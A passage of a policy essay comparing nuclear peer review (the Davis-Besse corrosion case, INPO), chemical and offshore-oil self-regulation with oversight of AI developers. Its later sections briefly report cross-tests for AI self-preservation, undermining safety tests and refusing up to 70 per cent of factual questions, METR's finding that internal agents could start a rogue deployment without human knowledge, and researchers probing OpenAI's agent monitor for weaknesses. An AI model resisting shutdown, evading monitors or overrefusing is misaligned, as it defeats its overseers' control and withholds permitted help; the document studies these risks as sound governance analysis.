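The point about total risk is fair, but the guideline limits the yearly rate, and the consultants called the NRC's way of averaging that rate "at best unusual". A company could use the same method to justify running at several times the permitted rate, if it stopped soon enough. GAO also found no sign that the NRC had used the averaged figure as a yearly rate until February 2004, which was after the consultants had challenged the estimate.

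Even by the NRC's method, the result depended on the choice of one uncertain number, which nobody explained at the time. The staff first put the chance of a nozzle breaking off at 0.034 a year, then reduced it to 0.02. In 2004 they said the lower number was a best estimate and the higher one had used more cautious assumptions about how cracks grow. The reduction of about 40 per cent brought the added risk over 47 days below the limit. With 0.034, the added risk comes to 0.000012, slightly above it.

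The consultants thought this number was too uncertain to be very useful. The NRC had not calculated a margin of error. The consultants interviewed about a dozen people who had worked on the case but could not establish where the number had come from. Some attributed it to a scientist at a national laboratory, and others to FirstEnergy or its contractor.

FirstEnergy estimated the chance of a nozzle breaking at about an eighth of the NRC's figure. Its estimate left out four nozzles at the centre of the head because an analysis had indicated that they were not susceptible to this kind of cracking. The three nozzles later found to have cracks right through their walls were all among those four.

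Both estimates left out corrosion, which was their most serious omission. The NRC's staff considered only cracks running around a nozzle, although lengthwise cracks caused most of the leakage that dissolved the head. The NRC told GAO that its staff had not anticipated such extensive corrosion because the other six reactors had only small, dry deposits and the staff believed that Davis-Besse had tried to clean its head. The consultants thought the staff should have expected some of the acid to reach the steel as a concentrated liquid. The Electric Power Research Institute had published test results on this in 1998. An NRC official said the staff had not considered them because the institute had never formally submitted the report. The institute had not submitted it because the NRC charges a fee.

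The precursor programme later estimated the risk for the plant's last year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000. That is more than a hundred times the yearly figure from 2001, though it also covers faults in the emergency equipment. Leaving the hole in the reactor vessel head out of the 2001 figure mattered much more than whether to multiply by 0.129.

The delay did not cause the hole. As the NRC points out, the company would have found much the same damage on 31 December. But the plant ran for another 47 days with only the stainless steel lining holding back the water. In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months beyond the shutdown date. On the lower figure, shutting down on FirstEnergy's original date of 31 March would have left a margin of about two weeks. GAO objected to how the NRC had reached its decision to allow the delay, but did not call the decision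 itself wrong, given what the NRC knew.

### Why two layers did not back each other up

Inspection by both INPO and the NRC should be safer than inspection by either alone, because each can catch what the other overlooks. This works well only if they make different mistakes. At Davis-Besse, the company, the NRC and much of the industry believed that boric acid on a hot reactor head would stay dry. The company and the NRC also both relied on the company's records. The company's auditors trusted a condition report that said the head was clean, the resident inspectors trusted the company's plan to clean it, and NRC headquarters trusted the company's letters. Nobody outside INPO knows what its teams relied on.

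In a common-cause miss, several reviewers fail at once because they share a false belief or a source of information. Engineers worry about the same problem in equipment. A second emergency generator gives little extra protection against a flood if both generators are in the basement.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that two reviewers share a false belief about a certain fault. Each reviewer misses the fault 90 per cent of the time if they share the belief and 5 per cent of the time if they do not.

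One reviewer alone then misses the fault in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, or about 30 per cent of cases. Because the belief links the two reviewers' errors, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.245, or about 24 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in only 0.305 × 0.305 = 0.093, or about 9 per cent.

| Who reviews the plant | Chance that everyone misses the fault |
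|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two, if their errors were independent | 9% |
| Two who may share the belief | 24% |
| Three who may share the belief | 22% |
| Two, one of whom never holds the belief | 1.5% |

The second reviewer removes only about a fifth of the misses, while someone who assumed the reviewers were independent would expect more than two-thirds. A third reviewer of the same kind adds very little. Greater care does not help much either, because even if both reviewers were perfect whenever they did not hold the belief, they would still miss the fault in 24 per cent of cases. Finding one reviewer who does not hold the belief helps far more.

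The real probabilities are unknown, and reviewers who share a belief may still differ in how firmly they hold it. The example nevertheless suggests which extra reviewers would have helped most at Davis-Besse. A corrosion specialist who knew the test results would have doubted that the deposits were dry, and an inspector from France might have too. A generalist with no view on the chemistry could have asked to see clean steel, because bare metal would have shown the damage whatever the reviewer believed.

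The example also shows why neither the NRC nor INPO should be much reassured when the other rates a plant well. When the first reviewer misses the fault, the second also misses it 80 per cent of the time (0.245 ÷ 0.305).

### Fines, trials and 51 recommendations

The NRC did not let Davis-Besse restart until March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay a further $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001. Juries later acquitted a consultant and convicted an engineering manager and the engineer who had led the cleaning in 2000, neither of whom went to prison.

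These cases support the NRC's complaint that it had not received honest answers, but they do not explain why it missed the corrosion before 2001, when its own inspectors had the evidence and the company did little to hide it. As at Peach Bottom, the penalties were small compared with the cost of the shutdown, which was about 19 times the two payments combined.

The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC in September 2002. In *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report* (Paperiello, 2002), the agency's senior managers accepted all but two. One of the two would have let staff formally review important industry reports that nobody had submitted, such as the one with the corrosion tests. Paperiello answered that the NRC's rules did not provide for such reviews, though staff could still read technical literature to stay informed, as they could in 2001. The other would have had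 the NRC study how companies weigh the cost of inspecting nozzles. The managers thought this was the companies' business as long as they met the requirements.

By March 2004 the NRC had completed 21 of the recommendations. It had required thorough inspections of reactor heads since February 2003, and it had trained its inspectors on boric acid. Inspectors now had to review all of a plant's condition reports and check the previous five years for recurring problems. This last change addresses what happened at Davis-Besse, where each sign looked minor on its own. These reviews also take time, and the NRC had cut its inspection hours by more than a third between 1995 and 2001.

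In 2010 inspectors found cracks in the nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement head, an early test of the rules on reactor heads. The company repaired the nozzles before the steel had corroded seriously.

GAO thought that another badly corroded head was unlikely, but that the NRC might miss some other kind of slow decline. After trouble at other plants, earlier NRC task forces had also found poorly trained inspectors and information that did not reach the right people. The NRC had never checked whether its remedies worked. GAO recommended that it track the results of its reforms over the long term, write guidance on when to shut down a plant, and find a way to assess safety culture.

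The NRC rejected GAO's last two recommendations. It said its existing guidance covered the vast majority of cases, and senior managers had to use their judgement in the rest. It regarded assessments of safety culture as subjective, and thought that getting involved in how a company is organised would amount to managing it. Its commissioners had decided in 1998 to judge management by the plant's results. GAO replied that an inspector can look at how staff behave and how often problems return without telling anyone how to run the company, and that regulators in Canada, Finland and several other countries already did this.

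GAO had the stronger argument, because Davis-Besse's results had stayed excellent until the nozzle tipped over. The NRC had in effect conceded part of that argument by making safety culture a condition of the restart. It required FirstEnergy to have the plant's culture independently assessed every year for five years. In 2006 it changed its inspection programme for all plants. Inspectors now consider which weaknesses in safety culture may have contributed to the problems they find, and the NRC can ask a plant with persistent problems to have its culture assessed. The process still starts with inspection findings, so a plant where inspectors find little may never be asked for an assessment.

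### Fewer inspections again

The NRC is now moving back towards less inspection. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its oversight of reactors and reduce unnecessary burdens. Camacho reported that the agency's chair supports a plan for fewer inspections. If the NRC inspects less because INPO inspects more closely, it is relying more on INPO, even if no rule transfers work to INPO.

Davis-Besse had good grades, and they were one reason the NRC looked at it less, so good grades at nearly every plant are weak evidence for the plan. The invented example above is also weak support. Removing the second reviewer there raises the chance of a miss only from 24 to 30 per cent because the second reviewer may hold the same belief as the first, and the NRC would become more like that reviewer if it replaced some of its inspections with INPO's data and conclusions. The NRC would gain more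 by using the hours it keeps to look at equipment itself and by sending people trained outside the American industry.

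## Which conditions peer review needs, and whether AI developers meet them

American nuclear operators took up peer review in favourable circumstances. Seven conditions helped them, and anyone who wants to copy their system should look for each one:

1. The firms share a fate. After Three Mile Island, every operator knew that an accident at another company's plant could ruin its own prospects.
2. They compete little. In 1979 most American utilities had their local customers to themselves, so helping another utility cost them no sales.
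3. They use similar technology. A shift manager from one plant can follow what the crew is doing in another plant's control room.
4. They agree on a standard, so a reviewer can point to a written objective instead of a personal preference.
5. A regulator with real power stands behind the reviewers, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.
6. An insurer prices the findings. The operators' mutual insurer, NEIL, charges more for a plant with a poor INPO rating.
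7. They can lawfully exchange information. Antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves, has not stopped operators from inspecting one another's plants.

The nuclear industry had all seven conditions, so its experience alone cannot show which are essential. Chemical manufacturers and offshore oil companies set up safety programmes without some of these conditions.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

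In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. An accident at one company could therefore harm the reputation of the others, and in October 1989 their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada.

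Every member of the association had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes named areas for companies to work on but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

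King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, and covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. The method had three main steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
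2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and subtracted this from what it did emit. A positive result meant that the facility was dirtier than expected.
3. They averaged the results for each firm's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

Responsible Care members tended to pollute more than other firms of their size and type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, found no significant effect in either direction, but it relied on only the few firms that joined or left during those years. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

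The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. The reductions sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards firms outside it. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and that factory emissions are a poor guide to accidents or the other matters the codes covered.

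Adverse selection could explain the result, since poor performers may join a scheme to look respectable. So could moral hazard, since members may agree to the code and then not follow it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists both, along with free riding, as challenges for any industry that regulates itself.

Chemical companies had a shared fate and a written code, but nobody inspected them and no regulator backed the code. King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, which had fewer companies, less competition, and the NRC to penalise firms that shirked. They conclude that a scheme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and don't belong to the trade association. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according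 to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study covers earlier years, so it does not show whether outside checks helped.

### An INPO for offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 men. The presidential commission that investigated recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and gave its reasons in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commissioners concluded that the danger was not simply part of the job. They also doubted that the government could ever match the companies' expertise, partly because it could not pay comparable salaries.

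The American Petroleum Institute already wrote safety standards for the oil industry, and the government had turned many of them into regulations. But the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, and it had resisted a rule that would have required every operator to adopt a complete safety management system. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. The commissioners therefore insisted that the new body be separate from the institute.

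They saw three useful parallels with nuclear power. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry, the companies could afford a strong inspection body, and they needed the government's permission to operate. The government had even more power over drilling permits than over nuclear licenses, because the public owned the offshore oil. It could make membership in the inspection body a condition of drilling, whereas no law requires a nuclear operator to join INPO.

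The differences worried them more:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Rigs move between wells, and companies keep introducing new equipment.
- The oil industry ranges from global giants to small independents, and relies heavily on contractors.
- Executives wanted assurances that nobody would use their joint safety work as evidence of an antitrust violation.
- The head of the offshore regulator, Michael Bromwich, warned that companies might not want inspectors from other firms to see their technology.

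The commissioners thought an institute could work despite these obstacles. They noted that nuclear operators had also been badly fragmented before Three Mile Island. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told them that "safety is not proprietary", though he thought only INPO's general principles would carry over.

The industry did set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but through its trade group, the American Petroleum Institute. By May 2016 the center had 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 suppliers as members, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture*. About 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors worked in the Gulf. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) suggested making the center independent and membership compulsory. The center's director replied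 that he would love everyone to join and that the members already covered much of the industry's capacity (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016).

Seven years later, members accounted for more than 60 per cent of offshore operations. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found that the industry had become better at managing the risk of catastrophe. But the center's own safety indicators were mixed, and there was no visible industry-wide effort to strengthen safety culture. Contractors did at least 80 per cent of the work, yet the regulator could require only operators to have a safety management system. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the industry, credits the center with spreading good practice but says it has not gathered enough data.

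The center was only one of several causes of the improvement, as INPO was in nuclear power. After 2010 the government also created a new safety regulator, made safety management systems compulsory and tightened the rules on well control.

Insurance played a smaller role in offshore drilling than in nuclear power. In 2010, federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for most damages from a spill at $75 million, although BP's spill that year cost tens of billions. Congress considered raising the cap, but the effort stalled when smaller operators objected that they could not afford the premiums.

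In all three industries, a disaster was enough to start a joint programme. Responsible Care shows that such a programme may achieve little when members grade themselves, and the offshore center shows that companies may keep a new body under their own lobbying group unless the government stops them. The commission also cited a case from finance, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission decided in 2004 to let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market, the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

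### What the nuclear comparison can and cannot do

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear technology for lessons about AI and sorts them into four groups. Three cover the early history of the atomic bomb, international strategy, and treaties or international agencies. The fourth, on domestic safety regulation, is newer and more optimistic. The paper does not discuss INPO or WANO, which suggests that this literature has drawn little on peer review of nuclear plants.

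Supporters of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a very large scale. Critics answer that AI is software, which is easier to copy and harder to monitor than uranium. They add that AI changes faster, that private companies dominate it, and that people disagree far more about its danger than they did about that of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

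Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but copying a particular institution is justified only if the circumstances are similar.

### Would one developer's accident hurt the others?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks a severe accident at one AI developer would harm the others too. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though it did not fund the research. Trout calls American nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation", but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because no study has separated INPO's effect from other causes. His view that one company's accident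 can harm the rest of its industry has better support. After Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to provoke a similar reaction, because many people already distrust the technology.

No such accident had happened when Trout wrote, so the argument relies on what happened in other industries. AI developers may also be less exposed to one another's failures. People usually know whose chatbot they are using and can switch to another, so a developer might gain customers when a competitor fails. Some developers belong to large companies with other sources of income, which could survive a product ban that would put a start-up out of business. Governments may protect the industry because they consider it vital to national security and the economy. Trout accepts that a crackdown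 becomes less likely the more likely a rescue is.

Shared fate is therefore plausible for a catastrophe but doubtful for smaller failures. Shared fate can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, the case began to expose bad practice at both. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle, to spare the industry more bad publicity.

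Trout describes another danger, which would remain even if every developer put the public first. If any developer can release a dangerous model alone, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance of a mistaken release is 5 per cent with one developer, about 23 per cent with five (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 40 per cent with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce the risk by checking one another's judgement before a release, provided the reviewers do not share the mistaken belief.

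### Rivalry and trade secrets

AI developers compete much harder than utilities did in 1979. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Trout argues that for a start-up that depends on investors' money, falling behind is a more obvious threat to survival than a rare disaster.

Competition improves some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a developer that fixes the problem gains business. But customers cannot easily see whether a developer has prepared for a catastrophe. Trout's evidence that developers neglect such preparation includes news reports that some of them rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority, though the survey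 did not measure what the companies do.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that competitors can still take part in peer review. The companies that bought reactors to sell electricity in competitive markets all stayed in INPO, and Exelon lent a competitor an engineering manager. But all power plants sell the same product. A plant that learns to maintain its pumps better hardly affects another plant's sales, whereas an AI developer that learns to train a better model can take its competitors' customers.

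This makes visiting reviewers a more serious problem. INPO wants its borrowed staff to take good ideas home, but a reviewer at an AI developer could learn a valuable training method and take it home without copying any files. Algorithms are mostly ideas, which Trout notes spread between companies more easily than physical assets do.

Some of what a reviewer needs is less sensitive. A developer could show how it handles reports of dangerous behaviour, or who can overrule its safety staff, without revealing how it trains its models. Methods that improve both safety and the product, such as those that make a model follow instructions more reliably, are harder to share. A developer might therefore withhold the methods that most affect how its models behave, even if it is candid about its committees. Rivalry and secrecy limit what a peer review can cover, but they do not rule one out.

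### Similar models, unfinished standards

AI developers resemble nuclear operators more than oil companies in that they use similar technology. The leading ones train very large neural networks by broadly similar methods, so an engineer from one could understand much of another's work. There are also few of them, which makes it easier for them to notice when one is not doing its share. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit its proposed federal rules to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a single model. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the group expects these thresholds to cover only "a handful" of companies.

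Similar technology also makes it more likely that reviewers and the organization they review will miss a problem for the same reason, as happened at Davis-Besse. AI developers that use the same methods may have the same blind spots, and the technology is changing too quickly for them to build up the long experience that would expose those blind spots.

AI developers are further from agreeing on a standard. INPO's reviewers can compare a maintenance department with dozens of others that do the same job, but methods for testing whether an AI model is dangerous, or for controlling one that might be, are only a few years old. Each leading developer publishes its own safety framework, a document describing which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. ARI complains that developers can revise these commitments whenever they like, and that the state laws requiring the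 documents do not define what would make one adequate.

A reviewer could still check whether a developer does what it has promised. This would catch a company that skips its own tests, but a company that promised little would pass easily. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since each member set its own targets. If the developers wrote a common standard, they might settle on what the least careful member would accept, as the American Petroleum Institute did.

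### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, so the legality of peer review would depend largely on what information the reviewers exchange and what the companies do with it.

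Sharing test methods or accident reports is fairly easy to defend, because it helps every company make a safer product without limiting what it sells. An agreement to postpone a release until a competitor approves it is riskier, because it keeps a product from customers. An agreement to stop doing business with a company that fails its review is also riskier. A safety review should not include details of prices, customers or launch dates, which would look bad if found in its files.

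King and Lenox cite antitrust rules, which often limit how an association may punish its members, as one reason the chemical association had little control over its own. INPO's arrangement suggests a way around part of this problem. The insurer raises the premium or the regulator closes the plant, while the members themselves do not fine one another or block one another's sales. AI developers could likewise let reviewers report what they find and leave the penalties to others.

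Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer covers only the department's own intentions, so a competitor or customer could still sue. Trout mentions antitrust only briefly, but suggests that a law requiring developers to join a joint scheme could protect their safety work from antitrust claims. Congress would have to write that protection carefully, or established companies could use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers out.

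### Laws that could stand behind a review

Three states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The Illinois law is the first to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
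| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These laws would help a peer review. Reviewers could compare a published framework with what they see inside the company, and an employee who disagrees with the official account has some protection. From 2028 the Illinois audits will also provide a second opinion.

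AI laws such as New York's give reviewers much weaker backing than the NRC gives INPO. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company covered. At Peach Bottom, a small fine achieved little compared with the NRC's order to shut down.

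The federal government may already have something closer to that power. ARI states that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of advanced models, on criteria it has not specified. Developers have reason to fear such a decision, but a reviewer cannot warn a company that a fault might lead to a ban if nobody knows the criteria. The NRC, by contrast, ordered plants to close under a law, a licence and published rules.

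ARI wants Congress to set minimum standards and give the government its own examiners, like those who supervise the largest banks. Officials could also halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours, but would have to go to court to extend the order. If Congress adopted this plan, developers would have a regulator comparable in some ways to the NRC.

Other proposals rely on private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit them and report to federal officials. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five such organisations, while a similar bill in California failed. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency can, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

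AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. INPO also gets its money from the companies it inspects, but an American operator that dislikes its rating cannot switch to a competitor, so a single industry body has an advantage here over several competing ones. To address the objection, ARI would have government examiners do all the work at first. If a sound market for verifiers developed, each developer would eventually choose one verifier and the government would assign another.

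In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared voluntary and compulsory schemes for protecting AI models from theft and misuse. They drew on seven American compliance schemes in other fields and on interviews with experts. They rated industry-led certification medium-low both for the security it would achieve and for how likely companies would be to comply. Government-enforced standards scored high on both, but would cost companies the most. These ratings are judgements and cover only security, which is one part of safety. The researchers also saw a benefit in industry leadership, because companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them.

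### Who would insure the risk?

Insurers already cover some losses from AI, such as a customer's loss from a chatbot's wrong answer. Trout sees little need for the government to intervene in that market, where his employer does business. He wants compulsory insurance for catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. He would prefer the developers to own the insurer together, as nuclear operators own NEIL. It would inspect its members, set conditions for cover and pay for safety research that benefits them all.

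One advantage of a mutual insurer is that it would give each developer a financial stake in the others' safety. If five developers had to cover a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion for a mistake that any one of them made. Trout doubts that sharing losses would be enough on its own. From 1975, American nuclear operators had to share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, but they would have paid only afterwards. They did not set up INPO, or a mutual with real influence over safety, until after the Three Mile Island accident, which their liability insurer had not prevented. Trout concludes that members should pay premiums in advance.

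Setting those premiums would be difficult. Suppose a policy pays out $20 billion after a catastrophe. The insurer would pay an average of $20 million a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and $200 million if it is 1 in 100. Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to say which is closer, and a reviewer's rating would not settle it. NEIL, by contrast, has decades of claims for damaged equipment and lost output to work from.

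The premium might not influence a developer much anyway. At $20 million, it would equal 0.4 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, so a discount for a good review would hardly matter. The threat to withdraw cover would matter far more if no developer could legally operate without insurance. The Deepwater Horizon commission described a similar arrangement in nuclear power, where the insurer NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried to leave. But NEIL has many members. An insurer that depended on five developers for all its income would find it much harder to refuse one of them.

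## Setting up mutual review among AI developers

No organisation yet reviews AI developers the way INPO reviews nuclear plants, but parts of such a system exist. Two competitors have tested each other's models, an industry body passes warnings between its members, and in 2026 a few outside researchers began working inside the companies.

### The cross-tests of 2025

In early summer 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested the safety of each other's models. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, they tested public models through the APIs that software developers use, with some safety filters relaxed. The testers used artificial scenarios to learn the worst a model might try if it had the chance, rather than how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

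Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs. No model seemed seriously misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one factual test, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

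Each company used tests that the other had presumably not prepared for, which is an advantage of having a competitor do the review. But neither sent anyone to the other's offices or saw how the other trained, secured or internally used its models. A paying customer could have run much the same tests, though without the relaxed filters.

The arrangement also depended on a rival's permission. On 1 August 2025, before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but it was not obliged to.

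### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of advanced AI, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and dangerous capabilities.

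The Forum's information-sharing agreement is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the nuclear industry's sharing of operating experience. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before someone uses it against them. However, the agreement doesn't include inspections, so a member can ignore a warning without the others finding out.

### Outside reviewers inside the companies

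METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed four developers together in early 2026. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made that deployment very hard to stop.

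The companies had no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to disclose anything, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement, for example about which redactions to dispute.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. They also resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that Anthropic invited them and can ask them to leave.

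In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, set out narrower agreements with four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models and their safeguards, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise.

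| Developer and reviewer | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Anthropic | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can redact information in preset categories and decides what belongs in them |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
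| OpenAI, METR | OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves each person | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

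The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check METR's reasoning, though they still learn much more than the public ever learns from an INPO evaluation.

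Outside reviewers with access to developers' work have already published criticism that the developers might not have published about themselves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on three weeks spent trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, they found several new weaknesses.

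All these arrangements are third-party audits, in which the developer picks its auditor. A mutual body would remove that choice and make every member accept the same terms, which its founders would have to settle before the first visit.

### Members and money

An AI review body should define who ought to belong before recruiting members, or it may settle for whoever is willing, as the Center for Offshore Safety did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as models no more than a year behind the best. That definition includes Chinese developers, but they and their American competitors would be unlikely to let each other into their offices. AI developers could follow WANO's regional model by starting with reviews within one country or group of allies, and share incident reports more widely.

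A permanent review body should make it public when a member leaves. METR's offer to let companies leave silently helped it persuade four competitors to try something new, but in a permanent body, the member with the most to hide would have the most reason to leave that way. The founding agreement could require the body to announce each departure and say whether the departing member had unresolved serious findings.

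The small number of developers also creates a funding problem. If one of INPO's 22 members left, INPO would lose on average less than 5 per cent of its dues. If one of five AI developers left, the review body would lose on average 20 per cent, so any member could threaten the budget by leaving. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years' dues in advance. Donations might also help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though INPO spends more than that every year.

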